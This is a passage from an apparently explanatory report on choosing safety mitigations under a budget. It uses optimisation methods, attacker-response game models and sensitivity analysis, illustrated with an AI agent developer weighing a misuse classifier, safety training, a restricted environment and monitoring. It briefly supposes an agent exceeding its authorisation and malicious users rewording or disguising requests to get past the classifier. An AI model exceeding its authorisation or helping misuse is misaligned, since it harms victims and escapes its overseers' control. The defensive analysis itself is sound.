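Todinov describes the same effect in a network of pipelines that supplies a plant from three sources. The plant keeps running if at least one line delivers water, and a line delivers only if all its sections work. He proves that in such systems, a given number of improvements removes the most risk when they all go to the same line.

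A smaller version has two lines of two sections, each with a 50% chance of rupture. The plant has a 56% chance of losing its water. Replacing one section with an unbreakable one lowers this to 37.5%, a drop of about 19 points. Then replacing the other section in the same line lowers it to zero, a drop of 37.5 points. If the second new section goes into the other line instead, the chance is still 25%.

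Harmful side effects and measures that need each other also break the guarantees. For example, if monitoring makes leaks more likely, buying it makes the restricted environment more valuable. It helps to enter measures that need each other, such as the alarm and the response team, as one mitigation. A team can also run the greedy method backwards, starting with every mitigation and dropping the least useful ones until the rest are affordable. This backward search has no general guarantee either, but in the example with three certain risks it starts with the objective fully protected, so it can calculate how much protection would be lost by dropping a measure.

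### Exact methods

Checking every portfolio always finds the best one, whatever the formula. The only obstacle is time, because each additional mitigation doubles the number of portfolios. A computer that evaluates a million portfolios per second would need about a second for 20 mitigations, 18 minutes for 30, almost two weeks for 40, and 9,000 years for 58.

A search can often skip most portfolios. Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2019) use an algorithm that adds measures one at a time in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios*. If a portfolio breaks a limit and no later addition could fix that, the algorithm discards every portfolio that extends it. In the running example, M1 and M3 together already cost 11, so the search can skip every larger portfolio that contains both.

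Dynamic programming is much faster when benefits add. The analyst builds a table of the best achievable benefit for every budget from 0 to B, considering one mitigation at a time. For each budget b, the new entry is the larger of the old entry for b and the mitigation's benefit plus the old entry for b − c, where c is the mitigation's cost. With 100 mitigations and a budget of 1,000 units, the table takes about 100,000 steps. According to Todinov, Pigman and colleagues used this method on safety improvement projects in 1974 and judged it better than ranking by benefit and cost.

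The table records only how much money has been spent, not which mitigations it bought, so the method can't account for overlap. In the running example, it would add up the standalone benefits and choose M1 and M2, leaving a residual risk of 0.171. The greedy method accounts for overlap and reaches 0.167, even though it is only approximate. Dynamic programming is still useful if the mitigations fall into groups that affect entirely separate risks. The analyst finds the best choice within each group at each level of spending and then divides the budget between the groups.

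Integer programming is the most general of these methods. The solver first solves an easier version of the problem in which the developer can buy fractions of a mitigation. This gives a lower bound on the residual risk of any real portfolio. The solver then splits the problem in two, including a particular mitigation in one half and excluding it from the other, and calculates a new bound for each half. It discards any half whose bound is higher than the residual risk of the best portfolio found so far. If it stops early, it can still report how far its answer could be from the optimum.

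Standard solvers need linear formulas, but DDP multiplies terms. For overlapping pairs, the analyst can add a variable that equals 1 only if the developer buys both mitigations, with a correction for the overlap. The analyst can also write each product as the exponential of a sum of logarithms. If there is no cap and no mitigation removes a risk completely, the residual risk is then a convex function, so any local minimum is also the global minimum when the developer can buy fractions of mitigations. Convex solvers can handle this form. The cap makes the function non-convex, so a team that wants an exact answer has a practical reason to avoid it.

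### Heuristic search and the KEYS2 experiments

Heuristic methods look for a good portfolio without proving that it is the best. DDP has to be fast because teams use it in live meetings, where they want to know what they could achieve with one million dollars, then two, then five. Gay (2010), in *The Robust Optimization of Non-Linear Requirements Models*, cites a rule of thumb that a delay of about one second doesn't interrupt a user's train of thought and that ten seconds is the limit for holding attention.

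Gay and colleagues designed an algorithm called KEYS on the assumption that a few decisions determine most of the result. It works in rounds:

1. The computer generates 100 random portfolios and scores them.
2. It separates the best 10% from the rest.
3. For each mitigation, it compares how often the best portfolios include or exclude it with how often the rest do.
4. It fixes the decision most strongly associated with the best portfolios, and starts another round with the remaining mitigations.

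KEYS2 fixes one decision in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on. It therefore needs 14 rounds and 1,400 evaluations for 99 mitigations, while KEYS needs 9,900 evaluations.

The researchers had five DDP models but used two tiny ones only for debugging. On the other three they ran each algorithm 1,000 times and compared KEYS2 with KEYS and three established methods. Simulated annealing makes random changes and accepts some bad ones early on, to avoid getting stuck. MaxFunWalk mixes random changes with changes that improve the score. A* moves to the most promising neighbouring portfolio, one mitigation at a time. Average run times in seconds were:

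| Mitigations in the model | Simulated annealing | MaxFunWalk | A* | KEYS | KEYS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.577 | 0.122 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 58 | 1.258 | 0.429 | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.018 |
| 99 | 0.854 | 0.398 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.038 |

In 2002, an older method took 300 seconds on the largest model. Simulated annealing found the most expensive and least effective portfolios, and its results varied most from run to run. MaxFunWalk did better but was still erratic. On the two larger models, KEYS and KEYS2 found cheaper and more effective portfolios than A*, and their results varied less. On the smallest model, A* usually protected the objectives better, but it failed completely in some runs.

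Most of the improvement came from the first ten or so decisions, which supports the assumption behind the algorithm. KEYS2 also handled artificial models up to eight times the size of the real ones. On the largest, it took 1.35 seconds, compared with 8.06 seconds for KEYS.

But the experiments don't show how close KEYS2 came to the best possible portfolio, because nobody calculated it. Gay and colleagues left out integer programming, partly because others had found it 10 to 100 times slower than similar search methods on different problems. Even if it were 100 times slower than KEYS2, it would take about four seconds on the largest model. An organisation that makes this decision once a year can easily wait that long for proof that no better portfolio exists.

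The algorithms also solved a slightly different problem from the developer's, because they had no fixed budget. They scored each portfolio by its distance from an ideal point with the lowest cost and the highest attainment, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. This trades money against safety at a rate that depends on the ranges, much as equal weights do. If someone adds a very expensive mitigation to the list, the cost range widens and each unit of cost counts for less. A developer with a fixed budget could keep the search method but score portfolios by residual risk and reject any that exceed the budget.

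### Constraints beyond a single budget

Money is rarely the only limit. A classifier delays every answer, and monitoring needs staff to read the alerts. Each limited resource adds an inequality of the same form as the budget constraint. Suppose the classifier and monitoring each add 2 seconds of delay, the restricted environment adds 1, and users will tolerate 3. The previous best portfolio, M1 and M4, now exceeds the delay limit, so M2 and M4 become the best choice. Benefit per unit of cost is hard to define with two limits, because a mitigation may cost little but add a long delay.

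Other restrictions are also easy to write with the variables xᵢ. Mancuso and colleagues give formulas for several of them:

| Restriction | Formula |
|---|---|
| At most one of a and b | xₐ + x_b ≤ 1 |
| At least one of a and b | xₐ + x_b ≥ 1 |
| Probability of a failure stays within a regulatory limit | q ≤ limit |

A prerequisite has the form xₐ ≤ x_b, meaning the developer can buy a only if it also buys b. If monitoring worked only inside the restricted environment, neither M1 and M4 nor M2 and M4 would be a valid choice. The best remaining choice would be M1 and M2, at 0.171. The "at most one" rule also handles measures with an unusual joint effect, such as the test and the sensor on the airlock valve. The analyst lists the test, the sensor and the pair as three options, each with its own cost and effect, and allows at most one.

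When the budget arrives in phases, the order of purchases matters. Suppose the 9 units arrive as 5 this year and 4 next year, the mitigations keep working once bought, and the risks are the same in both years. Safety training is the best purchase for this year alone, leaving a residual risk of 0.232, compared with 0.239 for the classifier. After training, the best addition next year is monitoring, and the residual risks for the two years sum to 0.399. Buying the classifier first and monitoring second lowers the sum to 0.392. The developer should therefore plan both years together, though it may revise the plan next year. In the formulas, each mitigation gets a separate variable for each year in which the developer could buy it.

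Costs can also depend on what a mitigation finds. Gay and colleagues explain that DDP has entries for the cost of repairing problems that a test or inspection detects. Suppose monitoring costs 3 to install, and repairs cost 4 in any year when it catches the agent exceeding its authorisation. R2 has a likelihood of 0.5 and monitoring catches half of it, so the expected repair bill is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The expected cost of M1 and M4 rises from 8 to 9, which still fits the budget, but the actual cost is 12 in the quarter of years that need repairs. If the developer can't exceed its budget, it needs a reserve, or it must limit the chance of overspending instead of the average cost. Preventive measures reduce the repair bill. Safety training, for example, would leave monitoring fewer incidents to catch and lower the expected bill to 0.7.

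### Using the results to set the budget

So far the budget of 9 has been fixed, but whoever set it probably didn't know what a larger one would achieve. O'Reilly's *Risk Mitigation and Optimization*, a chapter in a security engineering textbook, puts the investment decision after the optimisation, which the analyst runs at several practical budget levels. For the running example, the best portfolios are:

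| Money spent | Best portfolio | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | M2 | 0.232 |
| 7 | M2, M4 | 0.167 |
| 8 | M1, M4 | 0.153 |
| 10 | M2, M3 | 0.141 |
| 11 | M1, M3 | 0.126 |
| 12 | M1, M2, M4 | 0.108 |
| 14 | M1, M3, M4 | 0.091 |
| 15 | M1, M2, M3 | 0.085 |
| 18 | All four | 0.060 |

No priority list could reproduce this table. Increasing the budget from 7 units to 8 replaces safety training with the classifier, and increasing it from 8 to 10 replaces both mitigations. A developer that expects its budget to grow should consider which mitigations it ultimately wants before it buys any it can't return.

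The table also shows how much risk a larger budget would remove. The next improvement after 8 units takes 2 more units and removes 0.012, or 0.006 per unit. Going from 8 to 12 removes 0.045, or 0.011 per unit, so a manager who looked only at the next step could underestimate the value of further spending. The reduction of 0.011 is equivalent to 22 victims of misuse. If the developer considers that worth a unit of budget, a budget of 9 is too small and it should ask for 12. The step from 12 to 14 removes 0.009 per unit, equivalent to 18 victims. The right budget is the one at which the developer no longer considers any further increase worthwhile, including increases beyond the next step.

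An organisation that starts from an acceptable level of risk can use the same table to find the cheapest portfolio that meets it. If the limit on expected loss is 0.15, that portfolio costs 10 units.

Spending the whole budget isn't always right either. Todinov objects that the knapsack formulation treats unspent money as worthless, like empty space in a bag. He gives an example with a budget of $30 million:

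| Option | Risk removed ($ million) | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 10 |
| B | 20.9 | 7 |
| C | 26 | 14 |
| D | 28 | 16 |

He states that the knapsack method would choose C and D, which remove 54 million in expected losses for 30 million, although A and B remove 53.9 million for only 17 million. This is a mistake, because the method would choose A and D, which remove 61 million for 26 million. His objection still applies, but less strongly, because A and D cost 9 million more than A and B and remove only 7.1 million more in expected losses. If the company can keep the 9 million or use it equally well elsewhere, A and B are the better choice.

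Todinov's remedy is to maximise a weighted sum of the risk removed and the money left over. The weight on leftover money is the least risk reduction that the organisation would accept for one more unit of spending. This is especially useful in a large organisation, where he thinks it is often impractical to optimise across all departments at once because there may be thousands of options and only local experts know them well. If all departments use the same weight, measure loss on the same scale and can pass on unspent money, none will spend a unit to remove 0.006 of expected loss while another lacks a unit that would remove 0.011.

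## Attackers who respond to the mitigations chosen

The classifier and monitoring (M1 and M4) were the best use of 9 units on the assumption that malicious users keep making the same requests whatever the developer buys. Engineers can usually make a similar assumption about equipment, but people who want to do harm often look for another way when one is blocked. After airports installed metal detectors, for example, terrorists shifted from hijacking planes to kidnapping.

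Attackers can also cause combinations of failures that would almost never happen by chance. Engineers may judge a power grid robust because only very improbable combinations of failures would bring it down. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) argue in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* that such a grid may still not survive an attack, because the attackers can choose the combination.

### How protection displaces attacks

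Suppose misusers have three routes to their victims, with these invented figures:

| Route | Expected harm per attack | Share of attacks | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60% | 6.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 30% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| All | | 100% | 9.0 |

A mitigation cuts the harm on route 1 by 80%, from 10 to 2. If attackers don't change routes, average harm falls from 9.0 to 4.2. If all attackers move to route 2, it falls only to 8.0. If half of those on route 1 move to route 2 and the rest stay where they are, it falls to 6.0. The mitigation therefore reduces average harm by between 1.0 and 4.8 in these cases, but the effectiveness table lists only the 80% cut on route 1.

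Displacement can also make things worse than before. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an invented record of two types of attack:

| Attackers | Successes with type A | Successes with type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

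Type B works about twice as well as type A for both groups, and type A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers mostly used it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would therefore protect against type A. If that protection drives everyone to B and each group's success rate with B stays the same, the share of all attacks that succeed rises from 29% to 49%.

The example doesn't explain why elite attackers so rarely chose the better method. Perhaps B required something that most of them lacked, which would also limit how many could switch. Still, a developer's logs, like the bottom row, show how often each method has worked for the people who chose it, which may be a poor guide to how well it would work for others.

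### A game in two stages

Game theorists treat the attacker's response as part of the problem. The simplest version has two stages:

1. The defender chooses a portfolio x that fits the budget.
2. The attacker sees the portfolio and picks the route that now does the most harm.

Let hᵣ(x) be the harm per attack on route r when the defender has bought portfolio x, and let sᵣ be the share of attacks on that route. In the model with fixed likelihoods, the defender chooses x to minimise the average harm per attack, Σᵣ sᵣhᵣ(x). In the game, the defender expects the attacker to find the worst route, and so chooses the minimax solution, which is the x that minimises the largest hᵣ(x).

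Brown and colleagues use such models to plan the defence of subway stations, oil pipelines and power lines. They assume that the attacker knows the system perfectly and uses that knowledge to do as much damage as possible. They call this assumption strong but prudent, since a defender who has planned for a perfectly informed attacker can't do worse against an ignorant one. They also found that public sources often contain everything someone would need to plan a devastating attack. If the defender doesn't know how many attacks an opponent can mount at once, Brown and colleagues advise solving the model for several levels of attacker resources.

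Some of these models add a third stage, in which the operator keeps the damaged system running as well as possible. In that stage, the developer might close accounts and update the classifier after the first successful misuse. Including the stage would give the developer a reason to spend on responding quickly as well as on prevention.

### Why the minimax solution spreads protection

The mitigation on route 1 reduces harm by 8 points per attack. Suppose the developer could instead divide that reduction among the three routes at the same total cost.

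With fixed shares, each point lowers the average by 0.6 on route 1, 0.3 on route 2 and 0.1 on route 3, so putting all 8 on route 1 lowers it most. The minimax defender keeps lowering whichever route is highest. The first 2 points bring route 1 down to 8, level with route 2. The next 4 bring both down to 6, level with route 3, and the last 2 bring all three down to 5.3.

| Allocation | Harm on routes 1, 2 and 3 | Average if attackers stay put | Average if all use the worst route |
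|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10, 8, 6 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| All on route 1 | 2, 8, 6 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| In proportion to contribution | 4.7, 5.9, 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Minimax | 5.3, 5.3, 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, proved in general that, when protection's effect is proportional to the money spent, the best policy against chance is to concentrate resources on the sites where they achieve most, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread them to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. The common practice of dividing money in proportion matches neither policy, as the third row shows.

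The minimax solution sometimes concentrates protection on one route. If an attack on route 1 did 20 points of harm, the defender would put all 8 points there and it would still be the worst route. A developer can't adopt part of a real mitigation, so it would list the portfolios that fit the budget, find the worst route under each, and pick the portfolio whose worst route does the least harm.

Some measures protect every route. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes border defence and intelligence in its model for this reason. The developer's equivalent might be closing the accounts of known criminals, whatever they ask the agent to do. A measure that cut harm by a third on every route would leave an average harm of 6.0 if attackers kept to their current routes and 6.7 if they all used route 1. The difference is small because attackers gain little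 by switching routes.

### The critique of threat × vulnerability × consequence

Security analysts often calculate risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. The US Department of Homeland Security used a framework based on this formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. R1 (help to a malicious user) has a similar structure, because its likelihood depends on how many people try and how often they succeed.

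Cox (2008) argues in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that scores from this formula can't tell a defender how best to divide a budget. The formula ignores correlations between its factors, and attackers create such correlations by choosing when and where to strike. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success is high enough. Suppose that chance varies evenly between 0 and 100%, with an average of 50%. An attacker who strikes only on days above 50% succeeds 75% of the time, and one who waits for a day above 90% succeeds 95% of the time. An analyst therefore can't assign a definite value to vulnerability without knowing how patient the attacker is.

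Cox also objects that the scores for separate targets can't be added. For instance, if a group can mount only one attack, protecting its first choice raises the risk to its second, so the risk to each target depends on how well the other is protected. He recommends two-level models instead, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

Even accurate probabilities can mislead a defender who overlooks what the attacker may learn. In another example by Brown and Cox, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or from both plans to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so the formula favours defending against B alone. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and tries A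 if it wouldn't. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- Defending against B alone: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- Defending against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

If the attacker can't do such research, defending against B alone is better. The right defence therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, which the formula leaves out.

Brown and Cox add that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because the attacker then sometimes calls the attack off. This seems to be a mistake. Fewer attacks occur, but the attacker succeeds in 72% of cases, because at least one plan works that often and the attacker always picks one that does. Without research, the attacker tries B and succeeds in only 60% of cases.

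An estimate can also become wrong because attackers learn of it. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two as too well defended and the bottom two as too difficult. The third-ranked attack then becomes the most likely.

Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answer that analysts can't take into account what they don't know, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice, or that a game model with wrong assumptions about the attacker would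 do better.

In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) ran a fairer test by applying both kinds of model to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found that estimating the probabilities of an attacker's choices directly is complex, especially when the attacker adapts. Models of the attacker's decision break the task into smaller judgements and show how the risk changes with each defence. However, the problem was illustrative, so the comparison doesn't show which method predicts real attacks better.

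### How far attackers really adapt

Full adaptation is an extreme assumption too. In the three-route example, 40% of attacks used routes 2 and 3 before the developer protected anything. Attackers who knew every route, could switch freely and wanted to do as much harm as possible would all have used route 1. Some attackers in the example must therefore have lacked the knowledge or skill to use route 1, stuck to a habit, or wanted something other than maximum harm. A fraudster, for example, wants money, and the most profitable route may not be the most harmful.

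Switching methods also takes effort, so an attacker who has spent months learning one may keep using it despite a lower success rate, or may give up.

*In the Opponent's Shoes*, by Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, reviews research on how terrorists make decisions and concludes that they are neither fully rational nor irrational. They weigh cost, risk and the chance of success, and have changed targets quickly when security tightened, but they don't always choose the targets that best serve their aims. These findings apply only loosely to people who misuse AI. Rewording a request takes seconds, so these people may adapt to a classifier faster than terrorists adapt to a guarded building, but learning to carry out a different crime could still take months.

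Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise between the two models. The analyst assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible goals and beliefs, then works out the best attack for each combination. The resulting attack probabilities change with the defence. Unlike standard game theory, this approach doesn't assume that both sides share the same knowledge, as *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) presents ways to compute the best defence when the defender has incomplete information about the attacker. Adversarial risk analysis requires many more judgements than estimating a single likelihood does, and a developer may have little basis for them.

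### Using both models as bounds

A developer without a good model of its attackers can calculate each portfolio's harm twice, first assuming that the share of attackers using each route stays fixed, then assuming that all attackers use the most harmful route. If one portfolio has less harm in both calculations, the developer can choose it without knowing how attackers will respond.

Otherwise, it can ask how many attackers would have to adapt to change the choice. Let m be the share who move to the worst route, while the rest keep to the original 60%, 30% and 10%. The average harm is then

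(1 − m) × average with fixed shares + m × harm on the worst route

With 8 points to divide, the best allocation depends on m as follows:

| Share who adapt | Best allocation | Harm on routes 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 23% | All on route 1 | 2, 8, 6 |
| 23% to 44% | 6 on route 1 and 2 on route 2 | 4, 6, 6 |
| Above 44% | Minimax | 5.3, 5.3, 5.3 |

The middle allocation gives an average of 4.8 if no attackers move and 6.0 if they all do. It is a reasonable hedge for a developer that knows nothing about m, since it comes within 0.7 of the best possible result in either case.

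Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, a more general version. The defender lists every set of attack probabilities that seems possible and chooses the defence with the smallest maximum expected loss across that list. This gives the fixed-likelihood solution if the list contains only the original shares, and the minimax solution if it contains every possible division of attacks among the routes.

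The two figures are bounds only if the number of attacks stays the same and the list of routes is complete. If everyone on route 1 gave up after the developer protected it, the remaining attacks would do 3.0 points of harm for each original attack, which is less than the supposed minimum of 4.2. An unlisted route could raise the harm above the supposed maximum.

The developer can apply the same check to its four affordable pairs of mitigations. In the earlier example, half of the harmful requests were disguised, and the classifier missed 50% of those while safety training missed 80%. Once malicious users learn that plain requests fail, they may disguise all their requests.

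| Portfolio | Residual risk if half are disguised | Residual risk if all are disguised |
|---|---|---|
| M1 and M4: classifier and monitoring | 0.153 | 0.182 |
| M2 and M4: safety training and monitoring | 0.167 | 0.210 |
| M1 and M2: classifier and safety training | 0.180 | 0.207 |
| M3 and M4: restricted environment and monitoring | 0.195 | 0.195 |

M1 and M2 leave 0.180 in the first column instead of the earlier 0.171 because the two safeguards tend to miss the same disguised requests. The classifier and monitoring remain the best pair in both columns. The restricted environment and monitoring move from last place to second because neither relies on recognising harmful requests. The table varies only R1. A fixed likelihood is usually adequate for R2, in which the agent exceeds its authorisation by accident, because nobody is trying to get round the safeguards.

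Malicious users can also leave for another company's product. The developer's first objective counts only victims of crimes that its own agent helped with, so its expected loss falls whether those users give up or succeed elsewhere. The classifier reduces R1's contribution from 0.144 to 0.043, but if half the prevented harm happens through a competitor's agent instead, the public gets only half that benefit. The classifier is still worth keeping, since no company would have one if they all dropped theirs for this reason, but the developer has reason to value measures that other companies can adopt too, such as sharing what it learns about new forms of misuse.

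The developer can estimate some of this adaptation from its own records by checking how many users reword a request after the classifier blocks it and how often they then succeed. It can't tell whether users who stop trying have given up or moved to a competitor. To find that out, companies would have to compare their records of blocked accounts.

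## Checking whether the choice survives other weights and estimates

At a budget of 9, the developer's best purchase is the classifier and monitoring (M1 and M4), which leave an expected loss of 0.153. That result depends on three weights, three likelihoods and about 20 judgements of impact and effectiveness, any of which reasonable people could have set differently. A sensitivity test repeats the selection with different numbers.

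### Watching the choice instead of the total

The main check is whether the best portfolio changes, because the total expected loss often changes when nothing important has happened. Suppose the team raises C's worst level from 100,000 exposed people to 300,000 and correctly adjusts both the weights and the impacts. The expected loss without mitigations falls from 0.350 to 0.250, but the agent would harm the same people and the portfolios stay in the same order.

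Two portfolios with the same total can differ greatly in which risks they reduce. One might cut misuse by 70% while the other leaves it unchanged.

One of the less certain estimates is the chance that the agent gives a malicious user usable help. The developer entered 0.2, but the experts' range ran from 0.1 to 0.4. Repeating the selection across that range gives:

| Chance of usable help | Best pair |
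|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | M3 and M4: restricted environment and monitoring |
| 0.12 to 0.36 | M1 and M4: classifier and monitoring |
| Above 0.36 | M1 and M2: classifier and safety training |

Between 0.12 and 0.36, the residual risk of M1 and M4 rises by more than a third, from 0.136 to 0.188, but the developer should still buy them. The two thresholds are more useful to a manager than a range for the total, because they show when the purchase would be a mistake. Liesiö (2008), in *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation*, similarly reports that in real applications people often understood uncertainty best when they saw which projects depended on the exact numbers, rather than how far the overall value could vary.

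### Changing the weights

Suppose some of the team think the weights should be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The analyst can move from one set to the other in a straight line and recalculate the residual risk along the way:

| Weights on A, B and C | M1 and M4 | M2 and M4 | M1 and M2 | M3 and M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.153 | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.195 |
| 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.175 | 0.200 | 0.179 |
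| 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.186 | 0.183 | 0.230 | 0.163 |

The best pair changes from the classifier and monitoring (M1 and M4) to the restricted environment and monitoring (M3 and M4) once the weight on misuse (A) falls to about 0.31. The restricted environment does not reduce misuse risk, so it becomes attractive only when misuse counts for less. Monitoring is in the best pair at every point along the line, so the two camps can agree to buy it now and argue only about whether to add the classifier or the restricted environment.

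A straight line covers only a few of the possible disagreements. The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 were an average over three groups, and each group's own weights favour a different pair of mitigations. The developers' weights favour M1 and M4, the users' M3 and M4, and the public's M1 and M2. The public puts 0.85 of its weight on misuse, so it would rather have two safeguards against misuse than any monitoring.

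### Changing the assumption of independence

At a budget of 12, the best portfolio is the classifier, safety training and monitoring (M1, M2 and M4), which leaves 0.108. The runner-up is the classifier and the restricted environment (M1 and M3), which leaves 0.126. This ranking depends on the assumption that safety training stops half of the misuse the classifier misses.

Let s be the share of R1 (help to a malicious user) that gets past both safeguards. The residual risk of M1, M2 and M4 is then 0.087 + 0.144s. If the safeguards fail independently, s is 15%. If training misses everything the classifier misses, s is 30% and the residual risk is 0.130, which makes M1 and M3 the better choice. The choice changes when s is about 27%, which means that training would have to miss 90% of the requests that got past the classifier. In the earlier example of plain and disguised requests, s was 21%,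 so M1, M2 and M4 are still the better choice with that much overlap.

If the developer buys M1, M2 and M4 and the overlap turns out to be complete, it ends up 0.004 worse off than with M1 and M3. If it buys M1 and M3 to guard against overlap and the safeguards turn out to be independent, it ends up 0.017 worse off than with M1, M2 and M4. The original choice is therefore still better unless complete overlap is much more likely than not.

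But safety training and monitoring could also overlap on R2 (agent exceeds its authorisation). If they work independently, 35% of R2 gets past both. With everything else unchanged, that share would have to reach 46% to change the choice, but if s is already 21%, a share of 41% is enough. Varying one number at a time misses combinations like this, so the analyst should also vary together the numbers that could be wrong for the same reason.

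### Robust portfolio modelling

Instead of starting from one set of weights and testing others, a team can start from every set it considers acceptable. Liesiö, Mild and Salo (2007), in *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection*, developed a method for this called robust portfolio modelling, and illustrated it with real data on road pavement projects. It works as follows:

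1. The team states only what it is sure of, such as "a full loss of A is at least as bad as a full loss of B". It can also give ranges for how well each project performs.
2. The analyst keeps every set of weights and scores that fits these statements.
3. One portfolio dominates another if it is at least as good for every remaining set and better for some. The analyst discards any affordable portfolio that another affordable one dominates.
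4. For each project, the analyst calculates the core index, which is the share of the remaining portfolios that include it.

Projects with an index of 1 are core projects, and the team can approve them without settling the weights. Projects with an index of 0 are exterior projects, and the team can reject them. The rest are borderline, and Liesiö advises focusing any further effort on them, because narrower estimates for core or exterior projects would not shorten the list of portfolios.

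Suppose the developer's team agrees only that A matters at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C. Expected loss is a weighted sum, so the analyst needs to check only the three extreme cases:

| Portfolio | All weight on A | Equal weight on A and B | Equal weight on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and M4 | 0.097 | 0.145 | 0.1749 |
| M2 and M4 | 0.138 | 0.153 | 0.1815 |
| M1 and M2 | 0.071 | 0.159 | 0.2083 |
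| M3 and M4 | 0.250 | 0.201 | 0.1753 |

M1+M4 dominates M2+M4 and M3+M4, which leaves only M1+M4 and M1+M2. The classifier is in both remaining pairs, so it is core. Safety training and monitoring are in one pair each, so they are borderline, with an index of 0.5 each. The restricted environment is in neither, so it is exterior. M1+M2 can be the best choice only if A's weight is above 0.67. If the team also agrees that the weight is not above 0.67, only M1+M4 remains, and no one has to state an exact weight.

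The conclusions depend on which weights the team admits. If it admits the weights on the straight line instead, three pairs remain. All three include monitoring, so monitoring is core and the classifier is borderline. One of them, M2 and M4, is never the best pair on the line, but it remains because neither M1 and M4 nor M3 and M4 beats it everywhere. Because such pairs can remain, a project's core index is not the probability that the project is a good choice.

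The restricted environment's rejection is also fragile, since raising its effectiveness against R2 from 0.60 to 0.61 would put M3 and M4 back on the list. A team unsure of the effectiveness figures should enter those as ranges too, although this makes the list longer. *PROBE* (2012), a decision support system, uses a stricter standard, under which a portfolio is undoubtedly robust only if no other portfolio of equal or lower cost could turn out better.

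Liesiö describes a telecommunications company that used the method to choose products. Staff rated each product by e-mail on expected profit, market risk and technology risk. Where their ratings differed, the analysts entered a range. The product-line managers then used the core indexes in a workshop to choose the final portfolio. Liesiö credits the method with helping people reach agreement, but he helped develop it. A successful workshop also doesn't show that the products did better.

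The method also assumes that a portfolio's value is the sum of its projects' values, plus extra entries for interactions between projects. *Robust portfolio modeling with incomplete cost information and project interdependencies* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2008) added those interactions, along with uncertain costs and variable budgets. If the list is short enough, it is simpler to calculate each portfolio's losses directly, as in the table, because safety mitigations overlap so much.

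### Pareto sets

A team that can't agree on any statement about the weights can compare portfolios on each objective separately. A portfolio is Pareto-optimal if no other affordable portfolio is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This comparison is the same as robust portfolio modelling with every possible set of weights allowed.

In the developer's units, the expected harm in the first year is:

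| Portfolio | Victims of misuse | Disabled systems | People whose data leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and M4 | 97 | 193 | 23,400 |
| M2 and M4 | 138 | 169 | 23,800 |
| M1 and M2 | 71 | 246 | 30,800 |
| M3 and M4 | 250 | 152 | 12,400 |

All four pairs are Pareto-optimal, so the approach rules out only single mitigations and buying nothing. But it also shows the trade-offs between the pairs. Switching from M1 and M4 to M2 and M4 would save 24 systems, but it would also lead to about 40 more victims and affect 400 more people's data. Few teams would need exact weights to reject that trade-off.

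In *A Bayesian Framework for the Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Cyber Threats*, Żebrowski, Couce-Vieira and Mancuso (2022) applied the approach to attacks on smart electricity meters. A successful attack could cost the utility money, endanger its workers and harm the public, and the researchers argue against adding up such different harms. They modelled two attack scenarios, seven kinds of impact and 22 possible security measures, which can form about four million portfolios. They required the chance of an attacker disconnecting more than 50 megawatts to be at most 0.5%, then looked for the Pareto-optimal portfolios at each budget.

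With a budget of $500,000, ten measures appeared in every Pareto-optimal portfolio, and three others appeared in about half. The operator had to choose between limiting how many people had privileged access to the network, which makes mass disconnections less likely, and improving the firewall, which also guards against sudden rises in electricity use and false failure messages from meters. At $900,000, the operator could afford all three measures and no longer had to choose. The costs and many of the probabilities were illustrative, so a real utility can't rely on these results to decide what to buy.

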